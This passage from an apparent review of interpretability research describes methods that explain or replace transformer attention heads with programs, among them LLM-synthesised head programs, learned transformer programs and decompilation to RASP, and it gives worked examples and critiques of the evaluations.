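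The paper makes its argument without experiments, but the edited states in Vis2State show that something close to such checkpoints is feasible for puzzles. Those states lie between calls to a language model, whereas Yang wants checkpoints inside the model's own computation. The model that fills in the states is as opaque as before.

A value can also meet both conditions and still be misgrounded. The `pedestrian` value in the ambulance example meets both, even though the network never sets it to true. The refund amount is easier to audit because its meaning is clear, and a rule that blocks any refund above the purchase price works regardless of how the system arrived at the amount.

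Yang names the choice of symbols as one of the main obstacles. A general-purpose model would need a vocabulary that covers everything it can talk about. The Cyc project began building one by hand in the 1980s but never achieved that coverage. Vis2State avoids the problem by letting the model invent a vocabulary for each puzzle, so a reader has to work out what the fields mean each time.

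## Replacing attention heads in a language model with programs

ViperGPT uses code to connect trained networks, but code can also replace parts of a network. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) start with ordinary trained language models and have another language model write a Python program for each attention head. They then run the original models with some of these programs in place of the heads' own calculations.

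A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The queries and keys determine its attention pattern:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

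The rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, and d is their length. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The head passes token i the sum of the values, weighted this way. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that the attention pattern A determines where information comes from, while a separate circuit determines what the head extracts and passes on. Hayes and colleagues' programs replace only the attention pattern.

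### Writing a program for a head

The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention patterns.
2. Put the strongest 2.5 percent of the weights into a prompt and ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone.
3. Compare the predictions with the real patterns, show the language model its best and worst cases, and let it revise the program once.

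The programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, a web page from an earlier stage of the project, print three programs in full. One is supposed to predict attention to upcoming punctuation. In shortened form:

```
marks = positions of tokens containing a punctuation character
for each position i:
    later = marks after i
    if later is not empty: share attention equally among later
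    otherwise: attend to i itself
```

BERT, one of the four models, adds a marker at each end of the text. For "Well, Tim ran." the program predicts this pattern, apart from a tiny weight it gives to every token:

| Attention from | to the comma | to the full stop | to the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| comma | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tim | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ran | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
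| full stop | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is probably an accident. BERT's markers contain square brackets, which the program lists as punctuation. A head that mostly attends to the end marker could therefore match this program fairly well without responding to punctuation. A reader can see this from the code but not from the program's name.

Another of the three programs uses the language-processing library spaCy to find and link grammatically related words. The library's parser is a trained neural network, so the program itself contains a neural module.

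### How well the programs match

Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU) to score how well a program's predicted attention weights match a head's real ones. They take the smaller of the two weights for each pair of tokens, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger weights. Suppose a head's real weights from "Tim" are 0.6 on the full stop, 0.2 on the end marker and 0.2 on "ran", while the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 and the larger ones to 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the IoU is 0.54. If a share s of the attention overlaps, the IoU is s/(2 − s), so an IoU of 0.79 means about 88 percent of the attention overlaps.

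The mean score was 0.69 for GPT-2-small, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2-small and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT's heads were harder to match, perhaps because its tokens can also attend to later tokens. In every model, the programs described some heads poorly, and a substantial fraction of heads scored below 0.4.

These scores are for the program in the whole library that best fit each head. Programs scored on the heads they were written for averaged only 0.46 in GPT-2-small and 0.28 in TinyLlama. For 96 percent of GPT-2-small's heads and all but one of TinyLlama's 704, a program written for a different head fit better. Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore not very good at working out what a particular head does, but it wrote some general programs that fit many heads.

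Many of GPT-2-small's heads match programs that attend mainly to the first token. Tokens in GPT-2-small can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. A head that attended only to the first token would add the same vector at every position. A program could describe that head accurately, but the head would move very little information.

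### Running the model with programs inside

To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads in the running models with the programs' patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They then measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Replacing 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity by only 16 percent, and it rose steadily as they replaced more. When they used a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, replacing only 5 percent of the heads raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000 percent.

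That test used the same collection of stories as the synthesis. On six multiple-choice benchmarks about science and everyday reasoning, the models could lose 30 to 40 percent of their original attention patterns without a significant drop in accuracy. But each accuracy was measured on 200 questions. If a model gets 60 percent right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a moderate loss on any one benchmark could go unnoticed.

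As a control, Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with random programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Llama-3B then got 48 percent right on PIQA, which has two options per question, and 26 percent on ARC-Easy, which usually has four. Both scores are close to chance, so the model performs poorly with arbitrary patterns in these heads.

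The result is a hybrid model in which programs compute the attention patterns of some heads, while the values, the other heads and all the feed-forward layers remain neural. In GPT-2-small, the query and key matrices contain about 14 million of the model's 124 million parameters. Programs for a quarter of the heads therefore replace less than 3 percent of the parameters.

### Why substitution is a stronger test than resemblance

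IoU treats all attention weights alike, but the effect of each weight depends on the value vector it multiplies. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.95 to the first token, whose value vector is almost zero, and 0.05 to a name that determines the next word. A program that puts all its weight on the first token has an IoU of 0.90 but misses the name, which is all the head contributes. Substituting the program for the head would reveal the mistake, because the model would get the next word wrong. Such cases cannot be very common in these models, since the correlation between IoU and the damage from substitution was above 0.9 in absolute value for all of them.

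A program can still pass the substitution test without reproducing what the head does, because any harmless pattern will pass if the model doesn't need that head. Some models even answered slightly more questions correctly after a few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues compare to the effect of pruning (removing heads). It is therefore fairer to compare a program with deleting the head than with substituting a random pattern, which can itself harm the model. Other heads may also compensate for a poor replacement by bringing the same information to the same token. Replacing one head at a time would then show no damage, even though replacing them all at once might.

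Averages can also hide rare failures. If a wrong program makes the correct token 150 times less likely, but only once in every 1,000 tokens, perplexity rises by 0.5 percent. Handling those rare tokens might be the head's function. Hayes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method almost completely captures the function of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that the models can do without these heads' own attention patterns on the texts and questions tested.

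### A heat map for the same head

An attribution map for the punctuation head would highlight tokens in one sentence. For "Tim", these might be the full stop and the end marker. Many rules fit this map, including "attend to later punctuation" and "attend to the last two tokens". The program specifies one rule, so we can test it on a sentence where these two rules give different results, such as "Well, Tim ran, fell and cried."

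But an attribution that measures how much each token affects the model's output through this head takes into account the values, which the program leaves out. If the head gave all its attention to a token with a value near zero, the scores would be near zero, showing that the head contributes little. The limits of attribution scores described earlier still apply, but the two explanations describe different aspects of the head.

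### Behaviour and algorithm

Sawant and Krejčí warn that rules extracted from trained networks in many cases approximate the model's decision boundary rather than the computation behind it. They are discussing logical rules for image classifiers, but the same is true of programs distilled from driving policies and partly true of programs for attention heads.

An accurate head program shows which tokens exchange information at that point inside the model, but not how the head selects them. The punctuation program looks up characters in a list, whereas a head compares vectors that earlier layers have processed. If those layers start to represent commas differently, the head's attention pattern may change while the program's stays the same.

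### Transformers that convert exactly into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid this gap by restricting the transformer before training. Their design has these constraints:

- Each token carries a set of named variables instead of a single dense vector, and every module writes its output to a new variable.
- A standard head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A learned table assigns one key value to each query value, and the token attends only to the nearest match. Other heads count matches instead.
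- Each feed-forward module is a lookup table with two inputs.

Training relaxes the discrete choices, so a head can at first read a mixture of variables. It gradually sharpens these choices and at the end selects the most probable option for each. Software then translates the discrete network into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

One small task shows how such a program works. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the program must return the number that followed this letter earlier. For a1b2b2a the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position:

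| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of head 1 | – | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

At position 7, the second head attends to position 2 because head 1 wrote "a" there. It then copies the token at position 2, which is 1. Researchers call a head that does this an induction head, and ordinary language models learn them too.

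Other programs are much longer. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy per token, so an answer with one wrong token in eight still counts as mostly right. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new models on the same tasks and also counted how many answers were right in full. The line counts are from the 2023 programs, before and after automatic pruning of the code:

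| Task | Tokens right, 2023 | Whole answers right, 2026 | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 100% | 324 → 160 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 97.5% | 1,309 → 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 1,503 → 635 |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1,893 → 713 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 16.5% | 1,880 → 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 98.6% | 9,975 → 892 |
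| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 95.8% | 5,406 → 733 |

On real text, the models did about as well as standard transformers of similar size. They scored an F1 of 76.1 on finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. But they got much worse as inputs became longer and vocabularies larger, and in the hardest setting standard transformers scored more than 50 points higher.

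Training seems to be the main obstacle. A short program with two heads can reverse a string of any length, but training on strings of up to 16 symbols produced only about 24 percent accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention choices by hand and trained the rest, all three runs reached about 95 percent. Sharpening can also destroy a good solution. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on addition, a model partway through training got 90.5 percent of answers entirely right in its relaxed form, but the program extracted from it got 14.2 percent.

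### Exact code that is still hard to understand

Reading a program's code can reveal errors that testing misses. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs got every test answer right but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. It correctly counted seven but answered six, because no training example had the answer seven and the program had no label for it. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all five correctly answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

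The ranking program was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. One line correctly counts four 4s. The last step chooses each answer by adding up weighted contributions from all the variables. Without this count, 3 would have narrowly taken second place, by 15.9 to 15.8. The count lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 and that of 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4. This explains one wrong answer, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm of the program, which has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines.

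Friedman and colleagues had already found that one sorting program relied on a variety of heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. Although the code is completely faithful to the network, they suggest reading the more complex programs as collections of understandable features instead of single algorithms.

### Extracting short programs from trained transformers

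Two papers from 2026 aim for shorter programs. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) also train a restricted transformer, but then summarise its parts. They test whether each head attends a fixed distance back or to the largest or smallest recent value, and they fit a formula to each feed-forward module. They treat the heads that match neither pattern as noise, because these heads did not influence the logic of the final programs.

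In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite entire small transformers, trained in the standard way, as programs in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace the network's normalisation steps. They then remove every part that has little effect on the output and replace the remaining matrices with simple operations where possible. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The remaining lines compute each character's share of the string and pick the largest.

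These programs come from the network's own weights, so they are better evidence of its internal algorithm than programs fitted to its behaviour. They are still approximations, since Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the model's output on at least 90 percent of inputs.

The method worked mainly on models that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Where at least one model still worked on the longer inputs, the method succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets). It failed for all six tasks and languages on which no model generalised. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple program, but it might contain short programs for particular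 jobs, as induction heads suggest.
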